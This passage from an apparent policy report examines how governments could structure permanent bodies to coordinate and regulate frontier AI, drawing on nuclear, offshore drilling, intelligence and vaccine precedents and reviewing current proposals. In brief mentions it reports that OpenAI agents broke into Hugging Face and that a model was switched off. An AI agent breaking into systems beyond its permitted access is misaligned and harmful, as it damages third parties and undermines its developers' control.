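- The regulator has published guidance, reports or enforcement decisions since 2024.
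- Several departments have jointly issued rules, investigated or taken other action.

A country needs all seven for the top tier. It can reach the second tier with a coordinating body, a regulator and one piece of published guidance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat both tiers as "relatively stable arrangements", and report that more than half of the countries have such arrangements for coordination. Their other totals imply 13 of 24.

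The countries did less well on practical capacity. Only seven reached the top two tiers on the indicator covering budgets, staff training and audits of the government's own use of AI. Six did so for reporting incidents and near misses, and about 40% for responding to emergencies. This fits earlier security reforms, in which governments found it easier to appoint a coordinator than to give the coordinator money and experienced staff.

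The indicators measure arrangements and published output, not results. None of the seven facts shows whether a coordinating body has ever changed a ministry's decision. The United States, for example, would get credit for its testing bodies, although its agencies worked at cross purposes over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

The method also favours governments that publish a lot. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh record "no" when they find no evidence in their listed sources, and warn that an arrangement may exist anyway. The method could understate coordination in a country like China, where the most important meetings are private, and overstate it in a country whose committee issues regular reports that ministries ignore. One of the 130 questions, whether the government acted on auditors' recommendations about its own AI work, comes closer to measuring results, but a country can reach the second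 tier without having acted on them.

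## Can a body that promotes AI, or works in secret, also oversee it?

Many governments have given AI oversight to an institution that already had another job. South Korea's science ministry both enforces the AI Basic Act and supports the country's AI industry. Britain's AI Taskforce, whose remit includes spreading growth, belongs to the same part of government as the institute that tests frontier models. An intelligence chief chairs Washington's Super Intelligence Force. The history of nuclear power and offshore drilling suggests that agencies that promote an industry tend to put off safety work that could slow it. Separating the two jobs has helped, but it has drawbacks and a later government may reverse it. Secrecy seems easier to manage than a promotional role, as long as outsiders can see much of the work.

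### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress founded the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, mainly to run the American nuclear weapons programme. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and left the commission responsible for making weapons, encouraging a nuclear power industry and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that one agency could not reconcile these jobs, and that the commission put weapons and promotion first. They were historians at the agency that later took over the safety work, and that agency had some reason to favour separating safety from the other jobs, but the episodes they describe are fairly damaging to the commission.

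The worst concerned emergency cooling. By the late 1960s power companies were ordering much larger reactors. If a big pipe broke in one of these and the emergency cooling failed, the fuel might melt through the containment building, which engineers had treated as the last barrier. Safety therefore depended on cooling systems that nobody had tested properly. The commission planned an experimental reactor in Idaho to study the problem, but it diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor it badly wanted to develop.

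In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary tests in Idaho. They heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it ran out through the same break. A real core was 144 inches long and differed in other ways, so the tests did not show that working reactors were unsafe. But the commission tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and power companies wanted faster licences.

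The news came out anyway. The commission then held 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling, which exposed disagreements among its own experts and destroyed much of its remaining credibility.

An AI testing institute could face the same temptation if it found a dangerous ability in a model from a company that ministers were courting. It could give in by delaying a report or moving staff to other work, without falsifying anything.

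Critics compared the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to a fox guarding a henhouse. By 1974, supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate the two roles, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Some of these supporters had a different motive from the critics. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing, and presumably speed it up. President Ford signed the law splitting the commission on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over safety the following January, while a separate research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over weapons and development.

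A journalist who covered the old commission disagrees with its critics, recalling in Public Utilities Fortnightly that its regulatory staff were scrupulous and challenged the rest of the agency. He blames the pressure on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which tried to micromanage the commission. Walker and Wellock also credit the regulatory staff with imposing high standards against the industry's wishes. The critics and defenders can both be right, because even scrupulous regulatory staff do not control what their agency's leaders fund or publish.

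After the split, the NRC made the final decisions on safety. This did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a valve stuck open, operators misread the signs and about half of a reactor's core melted. The old commission had approved the plant's construction, so the accident is weak evidence against the split. But it does show that a regulator needs competence as well as independence.

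### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

Until 1982 the US Geological Survey collected the government's share of oil and gas revenue, and did it badly because the task was buried among its scientific work. According to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service for this reason. The new service regulated American offshore drilling, but it also leased the seabed and collected the revenue, so its safety inspections of the rigs were now at risk of neglect.

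On 20 April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. A commission appointed by President Obama concluded that the Minerals Management Service had had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the beginning, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The service had tried for years to require drilling companies to keep formal safety management plans, but the industry objected, and the rule came only after the disaster. The service's budget for leasing and regulation had stayed flat or fallen over two decades, while deepwater oil production boomed.

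The service also had a reputation for corruption. The Associated Press's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026) cites a 2008 inspector general's report that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies and had used drugs and had sex with the companies' staff. The employees at the centre of that scandal sold oil and gas that the government had received as royalties, so it is stronger evidence of corruption on the revenue side than among the safety inspectors.

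Interior Secretary Ken Salazar abolished the service on 18 June 2010, according to the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. By October 2011 he had divided its work among a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office. Obama's commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, with its own law, a director appointed for a fixed term and funding from industry fees. But Salazar made the split by order, and the safety bureau still answered to him.

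#### Back together in 2026

On 10 July 2026 Doug Burgum, the current Interior secretary, merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's leadership and computer systems and made coordination harder. It keeps the revenue office separate and leaves the safety rules adopted since 2010 in force. It also blames Deepwater Horizon mainly on the companies' operations, whereas Obama's commission blamed both the industry and the government.

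The merger came as the workforce shrank. The two bureaus had about 1,500 staff under President Biden and about 1,000 by April, and a proposal would cut them to 874 (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). The new agency must also handle more oil leases and the country's first seabed mining. Democrats asked GAO to investigate because they feared weaker oversight (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In late August the agency's acting head announced that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), the oil services firm that supplied the cement for the well that blew out in 2010. His move does not show that he favoured the industry while in office, but it will do little to reassure the critics.

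### What a separate safety body can lose

A separate safety body may lose expertise, access and influence in government. Offshore drilling regulation gives some support to the worry about expertise. After the split, GAO found that the Interior Department still had limited capacity to identify and evaluate risk, and had trouble hiring, training and keeping staff. But the department already struggled to compete with oil companies' salaries before the split, so separation probably did not cause most of these problems. The pay gap is larger for AI testers. A small safety body without special salaries might be independent but understand little of what it tests.

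Separating oversight from promotion could also reduce testers' access to models. Companies give British and American testers access largely by choice, and may cooperate more with a department that can also offer them contracts or investment. But that access may depend on the testers being agreeable. A legal right to test would remove much of this problem.

The offshore evidence, however, suggests that a separate safety body can give safety more weight within a department. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that the separate safety bureau brought a safety official into the department's regular meetings with its political leaders. Before 2011, safety had mostly come up at those meetings after something went wrong. He thought a merged agency could also give safety a prominent place if its leaders wanted to.

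Separation offers less protection when one minister controls both bodies. In autumn 2025 the chief offshore safety regulator in Alaska, who worked for the separate safety bureau, wrote publicly that cuts had left his office below a sustainable level. The administration put him on leave after this made the news.

Critics also complain that independent safety bodies say no too often. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, including a "near-death experience" in the 1990s and an executive order from President Trump. A regulator that never has to build anything may well demand too much proof. Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the government's response to the 2010 spill, replies that safety rules exist to add friction. Both points have merit, and legislators can address the first by requiring a safety body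 to consider a technology's benefits, without judging the body's leaders by how fast the industry grows.

### What a security agency gains and loses by working in secret

A security agency has clear advantages for some AI work. Its staff already have clearances, so they can compare a model's abilities with intelligence about who might misuse those abilities. Staff who break into foreign networks are also well placed to judge whether a model can do the same. The agency can respond quickly because it has secure facilities and staff on duty at night, and it doesn't need to consult the public first.

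The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the agency's work. University researchers cannot find the errors in the NSA's classified benchmark, and a developer may struggle to dispute the result. Secrecy also makes it harder to reassure people. During the Three Mile Island accident, conflicting statements from officials and industry deepened public fear, and about 144,000 people left the area. An NRC official did much to calm those who remained by explaining the danger at a late-night press conference. An agency that rarely speaks in public would find it hard to reassure people in this way.

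The NSA may also want to use a model's hacking ability for its own spying. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it made nuclear weapons while regulating reactors. Civil liberties are a further concern, because any intelligence service would be interested in records of what people ask chatbots, and even the privacy rules for joint centres are still disputed.

Agencies may keep more secret than they need to. Until 2007 the United States generally did not publish even the total it spent on national intelligence. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in August that publishing the figure had increased public trust, and it had observed no significant harm to security. A budget total reveals much less than a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, but a testing body could often publish its overall judgement and an outline of its methods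 while withholding the dangerous details.

### Why America has no MI5

After the attacks of September 2001, some people proposed a domestic intelligence agency like Britain's MI5, separate from the FBI. They argued mainly that the FBI had long put solving crimes ahead of national security. The 9/11 Commission agreed with this criticism but rejected the proposal for a separate agency.

It gave several reasons. The FBI was used to collecting sensitive intelligence within the law, and an agency outside the Justice Department would be harder to supervise. If that agency abused people's rights, the backlash could make it harder to collect intelligence that the country needed. Creating the agency would distract the officials who were fighting terrorism and add another body that had to share information. The agency would also have to build what the FBI already had, including 28,000 employees, 56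 field offices, a laboratory and a network of informants. Finally, terrorism cases quickly become criminal cases, and often start from inquiries into smuggling or money laundering.

The advice depended on the FBI changing its habits, and on Congress creating a strong counter-terrorism centre and intelligence director. Congress gave both less power than the commission had wanted, but the House committee still came to the same view in 2026. The committee said the FBI had to disrupt plots inside the country as well as learn about them, which requires the power to arrest. It acknowledged abuses of surveillance powers over the past two decades, but thought a new agency would probably make such problems worse. The committee could not test that judgement, because the new agency never existed.

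Both bodies therefore defended giving the FBI two jobs, intelligence and law enforcement. The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs were a worse combination because success at one could hurt the other. An FBI agent who finds a plot early also helps the prosecutors, and the need to prove a case in court gives the agent a reason to respect the law. At the Commission, a licensing official who found a flaw in a reactor delayed the programme that the agency's leaders wanted to expand. For an AI body, combining testing with incident response therefore seems much safer than combining it with attracting investment.

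### Britain's attempt to have both

Britain opened the National Cyber Security Centre in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. The centre combined GCHQ's security experts with several smaller bodies. Its London staff publish advice, help victims of attacks and work with companies, while using intelligence from GCHQ, which works in secret.

The centre's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is a useful precedent for AI because an intelligence agency told the public, in some detail, what was wrong with a named company's product. Engineers with British security clearance examined Huawei's equipment at a site the company paid for, and a board chaired by the centre's head published a report each year. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. The next year it described serious defects in how Huawei developed software,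 which the centre attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

GCHQ also uses software flaws to spy. In 2018 it published its process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the manufacturer. It starts by assuming that it should disclose the flaw, and the head of the cyber centre oversees the process. This is better than leaving the decision to the spies alone, but everyone involved works for GCHQ or its partners.

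Parliament and the auditors were fairly positive about the centre. In 2018 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy called its creation an important step, but warned that demand was exceeding its capacity. In 2019 the National Audit Office reported that Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks, which use fake messages to steal information, had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years, helped by the centre's work. The audit office was less confident about the wider cyber programme, which the Cabinet Office had begun without a proper business case. The government had also moved or lent more than a third of the programme's planned funding for its first two years to other security priorities, including counter-terrorism.

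Some of the drawbacks of secrecy remain. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover GCHQ, so a citizen cannot use it to demand the centre's records. Companies that distrust an intelligence agency may also hesitate to report an attack to it. But the centre shows that a public-facing body can work inside a secret agency if publishing advice is a large part of its job.

### Where the comparison with terrorism fails

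The comparison with terrorism fits deliberate misuse, such as a group that wants a model's help to make a pathogen, better than it fits the companies that build the models. Terrorists hide, so governments need informants and intercepted messages to learn what they are doing. AI companies are easy to find, and a government with the right laws can demand their documents and inspect their systems. That may require more engineers and inspectors than spies. Governments also depend on these companies, because they employ most of the experts and sell government agencies the models they use.

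Shutting down an AI model can deprive people of something useful, a loss that a counter-terrorism agency never has to consider when it shuts down a terrorist group. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, the customers who lost access included those who used it to fix software flaws. Someone has to weigh such losses against the danger, but that person need not run the safety body. The safety body can report how dangerous a model is and leave ministers to decide whether to accept the risk and explain their decision in public.

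Harm from AI can also happen by accident. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. No intelligence agency could have warned of it, because nobody had planned it. No enemy directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, either.

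Preventing accidents depends on inspections, good design rules and reports of near misses that reach everyone who runs a similar system. Intelligence agencies are used to restricting such reports, for fear that an enemy will read them. Nuclear power and offshore drilling are closer comparisons for AI, since private companies run both, society benefits from them and most of the harm is unintended. But regulators could spend years examining a reactor that would then stay in one place for decades, whereas developers can replace an AI model within months and run copies of it worldwide.

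An accident and an attack may look the same at first. Until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, investigators could reasonably have suspected criminals or a foreign state. A safety body and a security agency would therefore both need to see the early reports, even if only one later handled the case.

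## What powers and legal footing would a permanent body need?

A prime minister or president can issue an order giving a permanent body most of the powers it needs to coordinate ministries, but giving it power over AI companies generally requires a law. The most useful powers are probably a right to information, a deadline for settling disputes, and some say over spending before ministries commit the money. Each of the main current proposals leaves out at least one of these.

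### A temporary body: the Vaccine Taskforce

Britain has modelled two AI taskforces on the Vaccine Taskforce, which the government set up in the business department in April 2020 to obtain vaccines against Covid-19. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025), which inherited that department's science work, gave several reasons for the taskforce's success in a statement to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The taskforce had one measurable objective, to make a vaccine available by the end of the year if possible. It left drug treatments to others so that its leaders could concentrate on vaccines. Its full-time chair, the life sciences investor Kate Bingham, could make decisions quickly but answered to ministers. The taskforce backed several vaccines at once, expecting some to fail.

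The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes how the government approved vaccine spending quickly. The business department's investment committee reviewed proposals in seven to nine days instead of its usual four weeks. The Treasury raised the department's own spending limit from £70 million to £150 million per investment. Larger proposals also went to a panel of four ministers, who had met six times by early December and approved every vaccine contract. Officials still had to write a full business case each time.

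Coleman and Lawrence also credit a ring-fenced budget. But the auditors recorded only one ring-fenced sum, £13 million a year for legal and professional services. The billions for vaccines came through business cases, which the department revised as it learned what vaccines would cost. Quick access to new money may therefore have mattered more than a protected budget.

The medicines regulator approved the first vaccine on 2 December 2020, and vaccinations began six days later. By then the government had agreed to pay £914 million up front under five contracts, only one of which provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed. That was a sensible risk in a pandemic. But moving so fast also meant that the two health bodies with the most experience of giving vaccines had no regular senior seat on the taskforce's programme board until September. By August they and the health department had each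 set up a separate board to plan the vaccinations. An AI taskforce staffed mainly by experts on AI models could similarly identify a biological danger without involving the hospitals that would have to deal with it.

In the *Module 4 Chair's Statement* of April 2026, Hallett praised the taskforce but also credited decades of earlier research, Britain's clinical trials and an innovative regulator. An AI taskforce with the same structure would have much less to build on.

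The taskforce closed in September 2022 after securing seven vaccines, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Its supply work went to the UK Health Security Agency, and its programme to bring manufacturing to Britain went to the Office for Life Sciences (Research Professional News' *Taskforce to merge with UK Health and Security Agency*).

The taskforce was also meant to help build a permanent vaccine capability for the next pandemic, but this went badly. The government had committed £93 million to finish and expand a vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire. According to The Independent, the centre's sale and later mothballing were among the things that worried a House of Lords committee. Bingham accused the government of "dismantling" what she had built (Woodcock, 2022, *Former Covid vaccine tsar warns UK ‘dismantling’ systems for fighting future pandemics*).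 She was defending her own work, but other evidence supports her. The taskforce recommended a permanent vaccine agency in December 2020, yet more than three years later the head of the UK Health Security Agency told a parliamentary committee that she had not previously seen the taskforce's recommendations (The BMJ).

*Mission Possible* (2023) notes that the government was copying the taskforce model for cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction. In December 2024 the Lords committee asked for a "peacetime vaccines taskforce", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK needs robust vaccine development sector to prepare for next pandemic*.

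The goal with a deadline was met, but work on the open-ended one dwindled, partly because the Treasury had approved money only for work up to 2022–23. A temporary body suits a job that ends, such as building a secure laboratory for biological tests of AI models, but checking each new frontier model is a continuing job. A permanent body could still set up temporary teams, as long as it names in advance who will take over their work.

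### The main design choices

#### Who chairs it?

A prime minister or president who chairs the body can settle disputes immediately but may rarely attend. A senior minister without a large department has more time and less at stake in the outcome. A minister with a department brings staff and legal powers, but colleagues will suspect, often rightly, that the department's interests come first. An outside expert knows the subject but cannot overrule a minister.

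The Vaccine Taskforce combined expert leadership with ministerial control fairly well. An expert, Kate Bingham, was in charge of strategy, and ministers approved the big contracts. But Bingham reported to the prime minister, while the official responsible for the taskforce's performance reported to the business department. The government did not agree that official's exact responsibilities until November 2020, seven months after the taskforce began. An AI body should have the equivalent official's responsibilities in writing on its first day.

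#### How large is the secretariat?

A small secretariat has to choose its subjects carefully and can't easily take over the ministries' work, but it may also be too weak to challenge them. A large one can check the information it receives but adds another round of meetings and approval.

A permanent body might need roughly 60 or 70 staff, not counting scientists who test models. Two people for each of 20 ministries makes 40. Keeping two officials on duty day and night takes about ten more, since each round-the-clock post needs about five people. The rest would be lawyers and budget analysts. The total is close to the limit of 75 for the American cyber director's office.

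#### What say does it have over budgets?

The American drug director uses budget certification to push spending up, so an AI body with that power would also need a right to object when two ministries pay for the same work. Timing would matter too, because the British Treasury usually settles budgets for several years at a time, and a body that missed one spending review could wait years for the next.

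A small fund of its own would help the body in the meantime. The fund could pay for a shared testing laboratory, which every ministry wants but none will buy. But ministries might then stop paying for AI work themselves and wait for the fund to cover it.

#### What can it demand to know?

The body should be able to get information from ministries fairly easily, because the head of government can order them to answer its questions by a deadline, with exceptions for intelligence sources and personal records.

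Voluntary reporting encourages companies to be frank, but it fails with those that have the most to hide. Compulsory reporting covers every company, though lawyers may reduce each report to the legal minimum. A mixed system seems best. The law could require companies to report serious incidents and dangerous test results, including those from unreleased models, and leave other reporting voluntary. Companies would have to face a much larger penalty for hiding a problem than any they face for the problem itself.

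#### Can it give orders?

Coleman and Lawrence want the AI Taskforce to have powers of direction over departments, such as the energy and housing ministries, that hold up its work. This would be quick, but Parliament has given many legal duties to particular ministers, who must answer for how they carry them out. If a taskforce ordered a minister to approve a power line and the decision turned out badly, it would be unclear who should answer for it.

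A weaker power might achieve nearly as much. The body would assign a task, and the ministry would have ten days to accept it or object in writing. Silence would count as acceptance. If the ministry objected, a named minister or committee would have another ten days to decide whether the task should stand.

#### Where do the technical staff come from?

Permanent experts have no obligations to a company, but they are hard to recruit. The body could also borrow people from industry, who know the latest models but, like any seconded staff, have divided loyalties. The Vaccine Taskforce took 80 of its 202 staff from outside the civil service, and 38 people there registered at least one conflict of interest. The business department said it shared the register with the taskforce's managers every week. An AI body could share a similar register with its managers and keep borrowed staff away from their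 own employer's models.

#### Statute or decree?

A decree is quick to issue and easy to correct, which suits a body that nobody yet knows how to design. A statute makes the body harder to abolish. It can also give the body powers over private companies, which a decree usually cannot do unless an existing law allows it.

A government could first create the body by order, then legislate after watching it work for a year or two. The act would establish the body in law, along with its right to information and its duty to report, but leave its internal structure to its head. Even then, a hostile minister could deny it staff.

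#### Who audits it?

A permanent body probably needs oversight from at least national auditors and a scientific panel. Auditors are independent and good at finding delay and waste, but few can judge a test of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons. Scientific panels can judge such tests, though their members may depend on AI companies for grants or jobs. A parliamentary committee can question ministers in public, provided that some of its members can see secret material.

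Auditors can examine a public body's work before it is finished. The National Audit Office examined the Vaccine Taskforce while it was still buying vaccines. The auditors published the total value of the contracts but withheld individual prices to protect the negotiations. An auditor could similarly withhold dangerous details of AI tests.

### Current proposals

#### A watchdog for the whole of government

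de Minckwitz (2025), in *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, argued that Britain's institutions were badly matched to the speed of technological change. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, his main proposal was an Office for Superintelligence modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal forecaster. It would advise public bodies and audit how well the government had prepared. A council of AI ministers, one from each department, would write rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, endorsed the report.

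An independent audit would make it harder for ministers to neglect a rare danger, as they did with pandemics. But ministers who ignored an AI watchdog's warning might face no consequences for years, whereas bypassing the fiscal watchdog can quickly alarm investors. When Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without the watchdog's forecast, investors sold British bonds and the government soon reversed most of the cuts. The council would also be a very large committee, and its members would still work for their own secretaries of state.

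#### A much larger CAISI

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes expanding CAISI within the Commerce Department. The expanded centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67–155 million, after set-up costs of $155–275 million. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. Congress would authorise the centre for five years at first, and GAO would review it after three.

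The centre would also get its own computers. The memo cites an estimate that a testing cluster needs only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 for training one large 2024 model. Security would be harder to provide, because some tests require a copy of the model itself, which a foreign state would have strong reasons to steal. Without a facility that can resist such an attack, the centre could not safely hold the models it most needs to test.

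The memo proposes a good way to give the centre access to the president, but not to companies. It recommends only that the White House explore whether the centre needs powers to demand documents or models. The centre's director would be a Commerce Department official with the power to summon people from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which the Director of National Intelligence might well contest. The memo's target was full capacity by early 2027, but in late 2026 CAISI's budget was still a small fraction of the proposed sum.

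#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also starts from CAISI, and goes further on access. It proposes that Congress give CAISI a permanent legal basis and that its director report to a Cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. Developers would publish the findings and their response, and outside auditors would check each year that developers were following the safety rules.

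Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release. If it missed its legal deadline for an evaluation, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty. A deadline is reasonable, since a slow regulator can do real harm, but under this one the public would bear all the harm from a small budget. A company that disliked evaluations would also have a reason to lobby Congress to keep CAISI short of money. Developers would have to report safety incidents involving models in use and the theft of unreleased models, but not alarming test results. OpenAI would itself be evaluated, so it is not surprising that its plan leaves the final decision to the developer. Still, the plan would impose more on OpenAI than American federal law does now.

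#### Aviation and securities

A regulator modelled on aviation's would have the power that OpenAI withholds. An American manufacturer must show that an aircraft design meets safety standards before airlines can use it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground the aircraft later. A separate board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The system has an excellent record overall, but it relies on standards that engineers improved over decades of crashes. AI has few standards of that quality, so early decisions would depend heavily on judgement. The FAA also relies on manufacturers' employees for some checks, as it did with Boeing's 737 Max, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

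Another model is a private regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, inspects them and fines them. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A similar body for AI could pay experts well and change its rules quickly. But with only a handful of frontier developers, each would supply a large share of the funding and could threaten to leave. Federal law prevents this in the securities industry by requiring most brokers to belong. A self-regulator for AI would need a similar law and a public agency to oversee it, neither of which exists.

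### Build before a crisis or after it?

Governments usually find it easier to create strong institutions after a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this to international rules on AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements almost impossible for now, and that a serious AI crisis might change this. But they also find that governments respond best to crises through institutions that already exist.

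The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked staff in many British hospitals out of their files. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had opened only seven months earlier, but it had the expertise to coordinate much of the response. Central advice still came too late for some hospital trusts, which shut down their systems. A fix for the flaw that the attack exploited had been available since March, but many organisations had not installed it. An existing centre is a great help in a crisis only if hospitals have already acted on its advice.

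Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments give AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and the money to perform it. They also recommend preparing emergency powers, such as temporary limits on a company's operations, that would take effect under specified conditions and remain subject to the courts. They call their approach "second-best" because agreement in advance would be better.

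The three main cases, which include the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19, can illustrate the argument against waiting but not test it. The hurried founding of the Department of Homeland Security does support it, though. The best argument for waiting is that a body built early may prepare for the wrong danger, as Britain's pandemic planners did when they focused on influenza. Automatic triggers have the same weakness, since a threshold written for today's models may be outdated in a year.

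A sensible compromise is to hire the testing staff and set up the reporting channels now, and to draft the stronger powers in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a good precedent, in which American officials had a full draft of limits on a group of powerful greenhouse gases years before other countries were ready to agree in 2016. Parliament or Congress could debate a draft emergency law on AI before a crisis, while members have time to read it.

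### An invented case: a dangerous model before release

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model in three weeks. Its own tests suggest that the model can guide someone with a basic biology degree through the steps where most people trying to make a dangerous pathogen would fail. The testers are not certain, because they used few volunteers and harmless microbes. The company's engineers already use the model every day. The model's filters stop most of the dangerous answers, and a medical charity is waiting to use it for vaccine research.

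Someone has to decide whether to delay the release, whether the engineers may keep using the model, how to protect it from theft, and whom to warn.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who can act | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of ministers | The testing institute, if the company chooses to tell it; then one ministry, then the others | The company; a ministry that finds a suitable older law | Before the first report, and again when ministers disagree |
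| Coordinator with budget certification | The coordinator, if the company or an agency passes it on | The company; agencies that accept the coordinator's request | When the company or an agency refuses |
| Single regulator | The regulator, because the law requires a report | The regulator, subject to the courts | When the decision needs secret intelligence or other ministries |

Suppose that, under the committee, the company tells the testing institute after two days. The institute informs its ministry, which takes a few more days to check the result and ask for a meeting. The health minister wants a delay. The business minister wants to release the model with better filters. The intelligence chief knows of a group that is looking for such help, but cannot say so in front of everyone. If the prime minister chairs the meeting, they may still agree within a week. They can then ask the company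 to wait, but if it refuses, officials have to search for an existing law that would let them compel it.

The coordinator is faster because there is one person to call, who can bring in the biologists and the intelligence agencies the same day and take a dispute to the president that evening. Budget certification helps only if the coordinator used it earlier to make the health ministry pay for a laboratory that can now repeat the test. It has no effect in these three weeks, because the agencies settled their budgets months ago. The coordinator still has no more power over the company than the committee does.

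The regulator can order a delay at once if the law covers unreleased models. Its tests may take longer than three weeks, and it may be too cautious, since the public will blame it for an attack but not for a vaccine that arrives late. It also knows little about who might misuse the model, so it would need a channel to the intelligence agencies, such as Hersman's proposed fusion centre. Others would still have to warn hospitals, find suspects and talk to allies. If the developer is abroad, the regulator may be able to block sales at home but not the model's use elsewhere.

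A regulator and a coordinator therefore work better together than alone. The regulator could impose a short pause by itself, for example 14 days. A longer pause would need a minister's agreement and a quick route to court. The coordinator would use that time to get the test repeated, bring in the intelligence and prepare the hospitals. Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, CAISI could recommend a delay, and the company could publish its reasons for disagreeing and release the model on schedule.

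### How to judge such a body

The absence of a disaster says little about whether the body works, and counts of meetings and reports are not much better. Auditors could instead follow what happens to particular warnings and disputes:

- Hours from a company's first alarming test result to the moment when an official with power to act knows about it. Auditors can reconstruct this from company and government records.
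- Days from a ministry's formal objection to a final decision, and the number of disputes still open after a month.
- Cases in which a ministry changed a plan, a budget or a rule because of the body. Ministries should confirm these, since the body will be tempted to claim too many.
- The share of frontier models that the body tested before anyone put them to serious use, inside the company as well as outside.
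- False alarms, including how long each pause lasted and what users lost.
- The share of lessons from exercises that ministries have acted on within a year. Officials had still not acted on most of the lessons of the Cygnus pandemic exercise when Covid-19 arrived.
- Technical posts that are vacant, and how many experts leave each year.

Auditors should start measuring before the body opens so that they can later tell whether it improved anything. They could also test the body without warning by having a cooperative company file a realistic but invented report on a Friday evening. A few people at the top would need to know the report was invented, so that nobody shuts down a real model in response.
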